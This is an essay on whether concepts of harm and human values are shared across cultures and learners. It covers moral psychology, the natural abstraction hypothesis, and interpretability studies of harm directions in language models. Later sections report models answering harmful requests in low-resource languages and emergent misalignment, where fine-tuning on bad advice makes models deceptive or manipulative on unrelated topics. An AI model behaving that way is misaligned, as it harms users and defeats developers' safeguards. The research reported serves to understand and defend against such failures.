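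*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) studied how 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines attribute moral standing. In all six countries, moral standing was most strongly related to perceived sentience, the capacity to feel. If this holds more widely, many disagreements about who is a victim are disagreements about who can feel. People who think the dead can suffer would then count the unburied man as a victim for the same reason that everyone counts the woman with the broken arm.

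Sentience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because few people who rank a forest above a foreigner can think the forest feels more. This preference is also common within countries. *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness* used several data sets, including large international surveys, and found that at least 25% of participants valued nature more than humans, while about 35% put humans first. National characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned. We can therefore predict little about someone's answer from their country, and comparisons of national averages leave out most of the disagreement.

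### Is every moral judgment about harm?

Shweder, an American anthropologist, has long argued that morality is about more than harm. In research in India in the 1980s, he and his colleagues found that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Shweder later grouped moral reasons into those about autonomy, including harm, rights and justice; those about community, such as duty and respect for rank; and those about divinity, such as purity and the sacred. Haidt's foundations build on this scheme. On this pluralist view, people can condemn the son without thinking he has harmed anyone.

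The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein disagree. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), they argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. They think people have a mental template in which someone intentionally causes damage to a vulnerable victim, and the better an act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. In their view, societies differ morally because they see different victims and different kinds of damage. The Brahmins' judgment fits the theory if they believe the son's behaviour endangers his father's soul.

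Haidt's interviews provide some support for Gray and Schein. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt reports that he had tried to remove every victim from his stories, yet in 38% of the 1,620 times people heard one, they said somebody was harmed. In one story, a woman cuts up a flag, and some people thought the pieces might clog her toilet. Haidt suspected that people condemned the act first and then invented a victim to justify themselves.

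If Haidt is right, people should find fewer victims when they have no time to invent them. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) and found that participants were more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless acts when they had to answer quickly. This counts against the idea that people find victims only through slow, deliberate reasoning, but an immediate feeling of disapproval could still make an act seem harmful. Some philosophers suspect this happens with the word "harm", and it would explain these results about as well.

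Research on political disagreement also supports Gray and Schein. Stewart-Williams's *Who Counts as a Victim?* reproduces the abstract of twelve studies by Jake Womick and colleagues on whom liberals and conservatives see as especially vulnerable. The possible victims fell into four clusters: the environment, marginalised people, powerful people and the divine. Differences over who was vulnerable usually explained the link between politics and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did. Changing people's assumptions about vulnerability also changed their moral judgments. But liberals and conservatives in one country usually share a language and much of their history, so these studies are weaker evidence about societies that do not.

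Whether perceived harm explains moral judgment also depends on how broadly harm is defined. If it means injury, loss and distress, the theory is wrong about many people in Haidt's interviews, who condemned acts they did not think harmful. Schein and Gray, whose subtitle is *Reinventing Moral Judgment by Redefining Harm*, also include damage to souls and to society. Almost any wrong can be harmful in this sense, since disobedience damages authority and disloyalty damages the group. The claim that people see harm in every wrong is then close to the claim that they think every wrong is bad for something.

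The broader theory still makes predictions. We could ask someone who condemns the son to suppose that what he eats has no effect on his father's soul or on anyone else. Gray and Schein should expect most of the condemnation to disappear, while Shweder and Haidt should expect much of it to remain. But it is difficult to get people to accept such a supposition. In Haidt's best-known story, a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and suffer no ill effects. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many people doubted that the two would be unharmed. Participants who condemn the siblings while doubting this part of the story are condemning an act they think may cause harm.

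Beliefs about victims seem to explain a good deal of moral disagreement, but the claim that they explain all of it relies on the broad sense of "harm". In that sense, people everywhere could share the template and still agree on very little of what fits it. Harm ratings are also open to doubt, because if disapproval makes an act seem harmful, a population's ratings will partly reflect what it condemns. Two populations that rated incest as equally harmful might then share only a rule against incest.

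### Does "harm" translate into other languages?

In *Imprisoned in English* (2014), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that researchers treat English words as neutral names for parts of human nature, even though many of these words have no exact equivalents in other languages. She has made this case in detail for "fair" and for the English use of "right" and "wrong". If it also applies to "harm", asking whether everyone has the concept of harm is like asking whether everyone categorizes things as English speakers do.

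German and Polish divide up harm differently. The German word *Schaden* covers damage to a car as well as damage to a person's health or reputation. Polish has *szkoda* for damage or loss and *krzywda* for a wrong or injury to someone, often with a suggestion of injustice. Someone translating a question about harm into Polish therefore has to choose between them. *Szkoda* fits a stolen pension well, but *krzywda* seems better for a cruel insult. Participants might give different ratings depending on which word the translator picked, even if their moral views were the same.

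Moral psychologists have had trouble translating their questions. Atari and colleagues report that earlier researchers in Iran had difficulty translating a statement about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural". Among the purity questions in the new questionnaire, answers varied most between nations on whether people should treat the body like a temple, an image familiar to many Christians from the New Testament. Researchers usually check a translation by having a second person translate it back into English. This catches mistakes, but it can miss differences in what words cover. One translator might turn "harm" into *Schaden* and another might turn it back into "harm", although *Schaden* applies more readily than "harm" to a damaged car.

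One reply is that people can have a concept without having a single word for it. English speakers could enjoy a rival's misfortune, and recognise that pleasure in others, before they borrowed the word *Schadenfreude*. Wierzbicka can accept this and still hold that researchers cannot assume people have a concept just because a dictionary lists an equivalent word. They need other evidence, such as how people sort events.

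Wierzbicka's own theory suggests a second reply. She and her colleagues think that every language can express about 65 simple meanings, including "someone", "do", "happen", "because", "good" and "bad". We can combine these to say that something bad happened to someone because someone else did something. If they are right, speakers of every language can express an idea close to harming, even without a word for it.

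This shared idea would be thin, however, because it leaves open what is bad for a person, as does Johansson and Risberg's definition of harm as an adverse effect on well-being. Some linguists also doubt that even "good" and "bad" mean exactly the same in every language. If they are right, the paraphrase can't be translated exactly into every language either.

Researchers can avoid words that are hard to translate. Barrett and colleagues mainly asked people in ten societies how good or bad an act was, so they did not need an equivalent of "harm" in each society. To compare concepts of harm, they would have had to ask how bad the act's effects were for the victim.

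## Would different learners form the same concept of human values?

Researchers who compare moral judgments across languages assume that people can form the same concept without sharing a word for it. Some AI safety researchers have a theory about when this should happen in people, machines and anything else that learns. John Wentworth, who proposed it, calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis.

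### What matters far away

A tree contains a vast number of molecules, but hardly any of the details about them matter a hundred metres away. Randomly moving air molecules between the tree and an observer drown out the effects of the exact position of each molecule in the bark. A short summary, such as the tree's height, shape and species, covers nearly everything that matters at that distance. Wentworth calls such a summary an abstraction, and in *Alignment By Default* (2020) he calls it natural if it stays much the same whichever distant things someone wants to predict.

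The hypothesis is that most physical systems have a summary of this kind, and that many different kinds of learner will form roughly the same one because none of them can keep track of every molecule. Learners still need the relevant experience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere snowy. The hypothesis is about which concepts learners will form, whereas Lewis's natural properties are supposed to be natural whether or not anyone learns about them.

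### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. A latent is a hidden quantity that a learner infers to explain what it observes, like the trait behind people's answers to a questionnaire. Suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Alice explains what the parts have in common with a latent, L. Her latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

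- Mediation: the parts are independent given L, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L). Once Alice knows L, neither part tells her anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: Alice can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the positions of the molecules at one end from the positions of those at the other.

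If Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latent also makes the two parts independent, then his latent determines hers. Either part reveals Alice's latent, so the parts have it in common. Bob's latent must contain everything the parts have in common, because otherwise they would not be independent given it. It may also contain a lot of other information. If his latent is natural too, each determines the other.

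Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if these conditions hold. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who knows all of X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. For his latent to determine Alice's, X₁ alone would then have to determine hers. He could also use X₂, so X₂ alone would have to determine hers too.

The guarantee is only that a learner's model contains the information, which may still be hard to extract. If Bob tracked every molecule of the gas, his model would determine the temperature, but he might never calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent. They present this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

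### Two runs of one die

One of their examples is a biased die thrown 1,000 times, with the first 500 throws as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂. If the die lands on six 30% of the time, each set of 500 should contain about 150 sixes, and 19 times out of 20 it will contain between 130 and 170. A fair die would produce about 83.

If Alice does not know the bias and sees 152 sixes in the first run, she will expect roughly that many in the second. Once she knows that the chance of a six is 30%, the first run no longer helps her predict the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition. It also approximately meets the redundancy condition, because she can estimate the chance of a six from either run alone to within about four percentage points. Longer runs would give a more precise estimate, but two single throws would not meet the redundancy condition, since one throw gives almost no information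 about the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a similar case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. If she saw only the second batch, her average uncertainty about the result of the first would be 0.058 bits, where 0 is certainty and 1 is a 50/50 guess. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem implies that for anyone who knew the coin's bias, the uncertainty about which side was more common would be at most about 0.12 bits.

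### Two halves of a population

The same reasoning applies to surveys. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 randomly chosen people from a large population whether leaving a man unburied harms him, then randomly split them in half. If 60% of the whole population would say yes, the share in either half will be within about four points of that. Someone who already knew the 60% figure would learn nothing more about one half by seeing the other. This figure is therefore an approximate natural latent, like the bias of the die. With more questions, the latent would also have to include which answers tend to go together.

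The 60% figure summarises a disagreement, so it doesn't show that these people share a concept of harm, or any values. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* raised a similar puzzle about the claim that women are nicer than men on average, which nobody could discover by meeting one woman and one man. The answer was that only the average in a large sample has to stay about the same when any one person is left out, and individuals can differ a great deal. The share of people whose favourite colour is blue would also be a natural latent. If the survey question is badly worded, people in both halves of the sample answer the same bad question, so the figure also reflects the wording.

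The conditions can fail if the researchers divide people by community instead. Suppose one half is hill villagers, the other is coastal townspeople, and a learner is trying to find out what each community thinks about burial. If the two communities always agreed, either half would reveal their common view, which would be a natural latent. If their views were unrelated, the halves would have nothing in common to summarise. But if neighbouring communities usually agree and sometimes do not, the villagers' answers are evidence about the townspeople's answers without settling them. A summary of both communities' views would make the halves independent, but neither half alone would reveal it. No natural latent exists in this case, and real societies are probably often like this.

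A shared summary may still exist for some questions. In the same discussion, a reader imagined three boxes of donuts that all have the same ratio of big to small donuts, but only two of which have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The suggested solution was to treat size and flavour separately, which gives a natural latent for size across all three boxes but none for flavour. Similarly, populations might share a summary of what they think about broken bones but not of what they think about burial.

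These examples assume that someone has already chosen the questions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. One critic objected that to assemble the dogs, someone has to know what a dog is, or at least which features to compare. This may not matter much for dogs, because they resemble each other in so many ways that almost any sensible choice of features would group them together. The problem is more serious for values, because someone has to decide that a question about burial belongs in the survey and a question about colours does not.

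The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions. In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, its defenders concede that the result does not always hold when learners agree only approximately. People who believe in curses and people who do not will make different predictions about who will fall ill, so the theorem cannot guarantee that their concepts match.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, has a similar result and a similar limit. It treats concepts as a way of organising information so that a learner can find what is relevant to a given situation. *Elementary Condensation* gives the rough result that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. But *Condensation and Relevance* points out that this theory also assumes the agents already agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific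 instruments. X-rays could provide that starting point for injuries, but no instrument shows whether anything can be bad for the dead.

### Are human values a natural abstraction?

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asked whether AI systems would learn human values simply by being good at prediction. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody would know where to find it. The same is true of trees in a simulated forest, yet neural networks trained to predict often represent trees in a simple way, for instance with a single direction. Wentworth took this as evidence that "tree" is a natural abstraction and argued that "human" must be one too. He thought people's values were part of the "human" abstraction, much as a branching pattern is part of the "tree" abstraction.

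He estimated a 70% or so chance that a broad class of predictive systems would form a simple representation of human values. He thought there was only about a 10% chance that, without further research breakthroughs, this would lead to an AI that acted on those values. One obstacle is that any data people supply about what they want reflects their values imperfectly. A system trained on such data might learn to predict how people report what they want, just as the probes trained on malicious requests learned how people phrased those requests.

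Wentworth later said that the post had explained his view badly. He believes that the inputs to human values, meaning the things in the world that people care about, are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. A villager and a townsperson can both have the concepts of a corpse, a funeral and an ancestor, yet disagree about how much a funeral matters. *People who want different things might make different abstractions* includes a similar example. Two people with different tastes can share the concept of food, and each can understand that the other prefers some foods.

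He has since raised his estimate for the claim about inputs, together with the hypothesis itself, to at least 85%. But he has also said that the wide differences in values between cultures are his main reason to doubt that values are a natural abstraction. The concept of harm seems to fall on both sides of his distinction. A broken bone is an input, but whether a secretly leaked diary harms its owner depends partly on values.

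The claim that human values are a natural abstraction can also mean either that intelligent beings would form the concept on their own or that only those who deal with people would need it. In a discussion with Wentworth, another writer compared the first kind of concept to a sphere and the second to the exact shape of a human body. Many alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but they would have no concept of the human shape until they met humans. The writer thought the first claim false and the second probably mostly true. Since language models learn from human writing, their having a concept of human values is evidence only for the second. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than values in general to be natural abstractions, but he accepts that even these may be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

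### Would an AI's concepts be alien?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that no short formula captures human values, because evolution gave people a jumble of drives that helped their ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees are also a jumble produced by evolution, yet "tree" is still a useful summary. Complexity alone therefore does not show that learners will fail to form the concept of human values.

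Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI's concepts may be nothing like ours. In a passage that mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020, he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) and guesses that Yudkowsky's rejection of natural abstraction explains most of their disagreement about AI. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right to reject it. Researchers have since found many interpretable patterns in language models, so Yudkowsky's claim looks too strong for systems trained on human writing.

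Yudkowsky's own reply to the post was more qualified. He would not be surprised to find that an AI had a distinct concept of electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's makeup. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" if nothing in its workings resembled effort. He considers human values heavily reflective.

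Another contributor answered that people's behaviour depends on their makeup too, so a system that must predict what people do would benefit from representing what they want. This seems right, at least for a system trained on human writing. But a system can understand people's values without sharing them, as the same contributor accepted. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training could make an AI pursue a chosen concept, even one it had already learned.

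Someone else asked whether two humans should have the same trouble understanding each other, since their brains also differ. The suggested answer was that human brains share much the same design, so the differences between people are smaller. If so, reflective concepts should vary less between populations than between people and machines. They could still vary, perhaps most for harms such as humiliation that depend on how people respond.

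### Does the world or the learner explain convergence?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when learners form the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue. A tarantula will never have a good concept of Bulgaria, no matter how much information about the country it is exposed to.

The post uses a game to show that goals matter too. Players can change the colour of any square on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. Both see the same grid, and neither has enough memory for a separate rule for each square. The first player should form the concepts of a top and a bottom half, and the second those of an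 edge and a middle. The post concludes that the hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which comes close to saying that identical learners form identical concepts.

One defender replied that learners need similar surroundings to form the same concepts, but not similar goals or senses. Humans, for example, cannot see radio waves but developed a concept of them as science advanced. If capable, general-purpose learners with different goals failed to converge, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. On this view, a weak or narrow learner may use only some of the natural abstractions available to it, but a highly capable one needs nearly all of them, because doing without them would take an enormous amount of computing power or data.

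The grid is also an odd test of the hypothesis, because each game starts from a random arrangement. Players can't predict one square from another, so the grid has no structure to summarise, and only the scoring rules give them a reason to group squares together. The effects of an injury, by contrast, tend to occur together whatever an observer wants, so observers with very different goals have a reason to form the concept of an injury.

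Another reply was to put both players on the same grid. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and so would have a reason to learn the other's concepts. This may be how people come to understand values they do not share. A townsperson who does not care about ancestors still needs the concept to predict what her neighbours will do after a death, but only because her neighbours care about ancestors.

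Separately trained neural networks often form similar representations, but they also tend to have similar training data and designs, so this similarity alone does not settle whether their concepts of human values track real features shared across cultures.

### Too many concepts of human values

A shared concept would also be hard to find if learners formed several good concepts of human values. People use "human values" to mean what someone chooses, what they say they want, or what they would want after careful thought. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day, say she wants to quit, and be unsure what she would want after careful thought.

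Steiner argues in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* that different ways of talking about people involve different abstractions. If any of these abstractions is natural, nearly all of them may be, and they could even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then rule out many concepts of human values but still leave more than one. A person and an AI could therefore have different concepts of human values even if both concepts were natural.

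*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that AI systems should mostly use the most natural ones. It tentatively suggests that the most natural concept of values is a minimal summary of the values people would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue. One reader objected that this seems to concede the problem, because the system would learn something other than the values people intended. The answer was that a minimal model captures what different models of human values have in common.

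That answer keeps the concept shared by making it less specific. The overlap between the smoker's choices, statements and considered wishes may not settle whether a cigarette is good for her. Similarly, a minimal concept of harm shared by the villagers and townspeople would include the broken arm but might leave the burial undecided. Such a concept would be of little use in the cases people disagree about.

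### Learning about something that exists only in the mind

Learners can also agree about something that does not exist. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) imagines a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the screen, but viewers can still predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, or notice a scratch they had missed. Treating the images as views of one object makes them much easier to predict. Readers can likewise learn facts about Harry Potter, and be wrong about him, although he does not exist.

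According to the post, a person's values are like this, with the reward signals in their brain as the screen. People treat these signals as evidence of what they value. Someone who thinks he wants power may be surprised to feel squeamish about trampling on others to get it, and conclude that he was wrong about his values all along. Becoming a parent can change the signals for years, so it is more natural to say that the values themselves have changed. A rush from a drug is more like a fault in the television than evidence of what the person values.

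This account works only if reward signals are in fact easier to predict by assuming that a consistent set of values lies behind them. If they are not, the post accepts the sceptic's view that the person has no values to discover. Even when the condition holds, it can be unclear what the values are. For example, rats normally dislike very salty food but seek it when they are short of salt. Their values may have changed, or they may have valued the right balance of salt all along. The post suggests choosing whichever description predicts the signals more simply.

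In another objection, a person loses all their reward signals and gets a device for programming new ones. They would probably try to recreate the old signals from what they remembered of their values, which suggests that values are not just the signals. According to the reply, those memories are like a temporary copy of a database, which an engineer can use to restore the database after an accident, even though the database is the source in normal use.

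A person's reward signals are events in a brain, so they are part of the world that an AI might learn about. A model could therefore be right or wrong about someone's values, even if those values correspond to nothing outside the person's mind. But each person has their own signals, and the account gives no reason to expect everyone's to point to the same values. One reader pointed out that a child raised among people with a puritan work ethic may come to find dutiful work rewarding, while the same child with other parents might have learned to enjoy solving puzzles. If whole populations differ in this way, a model could learn each population's values accurately even if there were no single set of human values to learn.

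## What do language models represent when they class something as harmful?

A language model must learn a lot about what people call harmful in order to predict text such as complaints, apologies and court reports. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in models' internal activations, in more than twenty languages, and have also looked for representations of fairness, truthfulness, patriotism and other values. They usually find a direction in the activations that separates the examples they supplied, but it is harder to tell whether that direction represents harm, requests that a developer forbids, or a topic such as crime.

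### Computing a harm direction

The most common method needs only averages. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and record its internal numbers at the end of each prompt. They average the numbers for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. If μ_H and μ_N are the two averages, the harm direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

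Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction v that is one unit long. A new prompt with internal numbers h gets the score h · v, its projection onto v.

In this invented example, each prompt is represented by two numbers. The harmful prompts are "Help me forge a cheque" at (5, 3) and "Help me stalk my neighbour" at (3, 5), which average (4, 4). The harmless ones are "Help me plan a picnic" at (2, 1) and "Help me fix my bicycle" at (0, −1), which average (1, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the harmful average scores 5.6 and the harmless average 0.6, so a sensible cut-off is halfway between them, at 3.1. Four new prompts might score as follows.

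| New prompt | Language | Numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help me forge a prescription | English | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Help me write a wedding toast | English | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Help me forge a prescription | Swahili | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Help me write a wedding toast | Swahili | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |

The cut-off sorts the English prompts correctly but classes the Swahili forgery as harmless. The forgery still scores well above the toast, so the direction works in Swahili, and moving the cut-off to 0.7 would fix the problem.

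Averaging over enough prompts cancels out whatever varies within each set, such as whether a prompt mentions cheques or neighbours, but keeps everything that differs between the sets. If the harmful prompts are all about crime and the harmless ones all about household tasks, the direction will separate crime from household tasks, whether or not the model has a concept of harm.

### One direction in 23 languages

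Chat models often answer harmful requests in less common languages even when they would refuse the same requests in English. They may fail to recognise the requests as harmful, or recognise them and answer anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested both explanations on three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages, including English, Chinese and Polish, each had more than 1%. Six languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each had less than 0.1%.

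On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten common languages but only 43.9% in the six rare ones. They refused about 10% of harmless requests in the rare languages, so they were not simply refusing at random. (An automated judge counted the refusals. When people checked 600 of its verdicts, they agreed with 92.5%, and most of its mistakes were answers it had wrongly counted as refusals.)

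The team then computed a harm direction from the ten common languages and used it to score prompts in the others. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance for all of them. So the models' internal numbers differed between harmful and harmless requests even in languages where the models often failed to refuse the harmful ones.

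Harmful prompts in the rare languages scored lower on average, as in the Swahili example, so a cut-off chosen for the common languages missed many of them, especially in Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to find a better cut-off. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the direction inside the models, the models refused more harmful requests in the rare languages, so the direction seems to influence refusal as well as predict it.

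These results rule out the explanation that the models had no information about harmfulness in the rare languages. They do not show that the information was as good in those languages as in English. The models are also fairly small, with seven to nine billion parameters each, and the largest commercial systems may work differently.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that two Llama models and one Qwen model represent harmfulness separately from the intention to refuse. Showing that a direction influences refusal isn't enough to establish this, because the direction might represent only the intention to refuse.

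Chat systems add markers to show where the user's turn ends. Zhao's team compared a model's internal numbers at the last word of the request with those after the closing marker. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. At the last word, the wrongly answered requests resembled other harmful requests, and the wrongly refused ones resembled other harmless requests. After the marker, the wrongly answered requests instead resembled other answered requests, and the wrongly refused ones resembled other refused requests. The model seems to represent first whether a request is harmful, and then whether it will refuse.

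The team computed one direction from each position and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6) and of 0 with (0.8, −0.6). In Llama 2, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions averaged about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

Zhao and colleagues also designed a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different answers. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about how to kill the lights in a bedroom, the correct answer is "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous. When the team strengthened the refusal direction instead,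 the model generally still answered "No", which is also the kind of word that begins a refusal.

This is some of the best evidence that a direction inside a model has to do with harm, because it connects the direction to the model's use of the English word, and a plan to refuse would not explain the result. But the separation was far from complete. Among harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered, the harmfulness score alone identified 94% in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen, so the two newer models appear to have represented many of these requests as harmless.

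Separating harm from refusal also does not establish that the direction tracks harm. The direction might instead track whether a request is forbidden, because a model could represent a request as forbidden and still answer it. The word "harm" in the added question might also activate the category of forbidden requests.

### Other values

Researchers have used the same method for values other than avoiding harm. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for seven concepts: commonsense morality, duty, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They translated English examples into 15 other languages and tested three families of models, all now several generations old. Each test used two texts on opposite sides of a concept and counted as a success if the correct one scored higher, so guessing would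 succeed half the time.

The lowest average across the seven concepts, for any language known to be in a model's training data, was about 65%. The smallest model scored this in Chichewa, a southern African language that made up 0.00007% of its training text. A larger model in the same family scored above 81% in ten of the twelve languages it was trained on.

The directions varied by language. In a Llama model trained mostly on English, the English directions differed from those of the other languages, which were more alike. In BLOOMZ, a family of models trained on a more even mix of languages, the directions for the four rarest languages differed from the rest. Of those four, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to one language family, had similar directions, as did Swahili and Chichewa, which belong to another.

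Directions often transferred from common languages to rare ones, meaning they classified examples in a rare language at least as well as its own direction did. Transfer the other way was less common, except in BLOOMZ. One-way transfer could occur because the models learned an English concept of fairness and applied it to every language. It could also occur if speakers of both languages had the same concept, because a direction from a well-represented language may be less noisy.

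In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Chinese instead. They studied twelve values that China's government promotes as "core socialist values", including harmony, patriotism, integrity and the rule of law. A language model wrote dilemmas on topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and two trained students removed unsuitable ones. Each dilemma offered one action that upheld a value and another that put personal or short-term gain first. The team then had the dilemmas translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and language students checked the translations.

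Xu and colleagues tested four models, all of which answered the same dilemma differently in different languages. Mistral's model varied most, and its average support for the twelve values was about 30% lower in Chinese than in Russian. Yet directions they computed from Chinese text increased a model's support for the values in all five other languages. They conclude that the languages partly share a representation of these values.

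A model can therefore use related directions in two languages and still give different answers. Aziz's team similarly found that their harm direction worked in both Amharic and English, but that the models refused far more often in English. Researchers might conclude that a model has different values in each language if they looked only at its answers, or the same values if they looked only at its directions.

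The Chinese directions are harder to interpret. Every dilemma set a public-spirited act against a more selfish or short-sighted one, so the directions for "patriotism" and "integrity" might both largely represent unselfishness. That would explain why they transfer so well, because writing in all six languages often contrasts duty with selfishness. To show that a model had a distinct concept of patriotism, researchers would need dilemmas in which the patriotic act and the unselfish act differ.

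### A second language can change concepts in English

Existing models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what any one language contributed. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models. They trained some only on English and others on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The models had the same design and training method, and in the strictest comparison the English-only and bilingual models were trained on equal amounts of English from different documents.

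Two models can encode the same information along different axes, so the team first rotated one model's numbers to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 fixed contrasts, such as red against white or individual against collective. Because training involves chance, they also measured how much the English-only models differed from one another.

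The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this in all 32 comparisons. "Wedding dress", for example, could move towards red or white depending on the other language. The differences were larger once a model had processed words in context, and on average largest in its middle layers. So even when prompts are in English, what a model represents can depend on the other languages in its training.

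This would matter more if it changed which things a concept covers, and not only its conception, Shea's term for the associations stored with a concept. People who expect brides to wear red and people who expect white can both recognise a wedding dress. Mukherjee and colleagues measured associations of this kind. A second language might move "burial" closer to "duty" without changing whether the model classes an improper burial as harmful. The models Mukherjee and colleagues used were also tiny and trained on very little text, so a model trained on vastly more English might change less.

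### Do models have one concept of wrongdoing?

If a model had a single broad concept of wrongdoing, training it to do wrong in one area should make it do wrong in others. This does happen, and researchers call it emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations about extreme sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the copies gave coherent but misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time.

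Haseeb and Tahir then ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, by how much they pushed each copy in a misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, when about 0.001 would be expected if the lists were unrelated. Restoring the original model's version of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Restoring randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect.

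The three kinds of bad advice seem to work partly through the same mechanism. But this part of the experiment used only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same model, so separately trained models might not show the same overlap. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that the directions they found may reflect the content or style of misaligned answers.

Other researchers suggest that a whole character spreads. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. The paper interprets this feature as a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned training strengthened features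 for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, among others, in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Sarcasm suits a villain but has little to do with bad medical advice, so this evidence fits a stock character better than a general concept of wrongdoing. A model trained on many stories can predict that someone who lies and gloats will probably give bad advice too. These traits may go together in stories because they go together in people, or because writers like their villains to be thoroughly bad. Storytellers in another society might combine different traits. If their villains typically disrespect the dead, misalignment in a model trained mainly on their stories might extend to what it says about burials.

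Harm directions also provide evidence against a single concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk and found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions did. A model can refuse requests involving fraud and violence in the same way while representing the two harms differently.

An overall harm direction could hide differences in how a model represents each kind of harm. Suppose a model represents fraud and violence along perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher who mixed equal numbers of fraudulent and violent prompts would find a direction halfway between them, about (0.71, 0.71). Both kinds of prompt would score high on it, even though the model had no single concept covering both. High scores across many kinds of harm are therefore weak evidence that those kinds share a feature.

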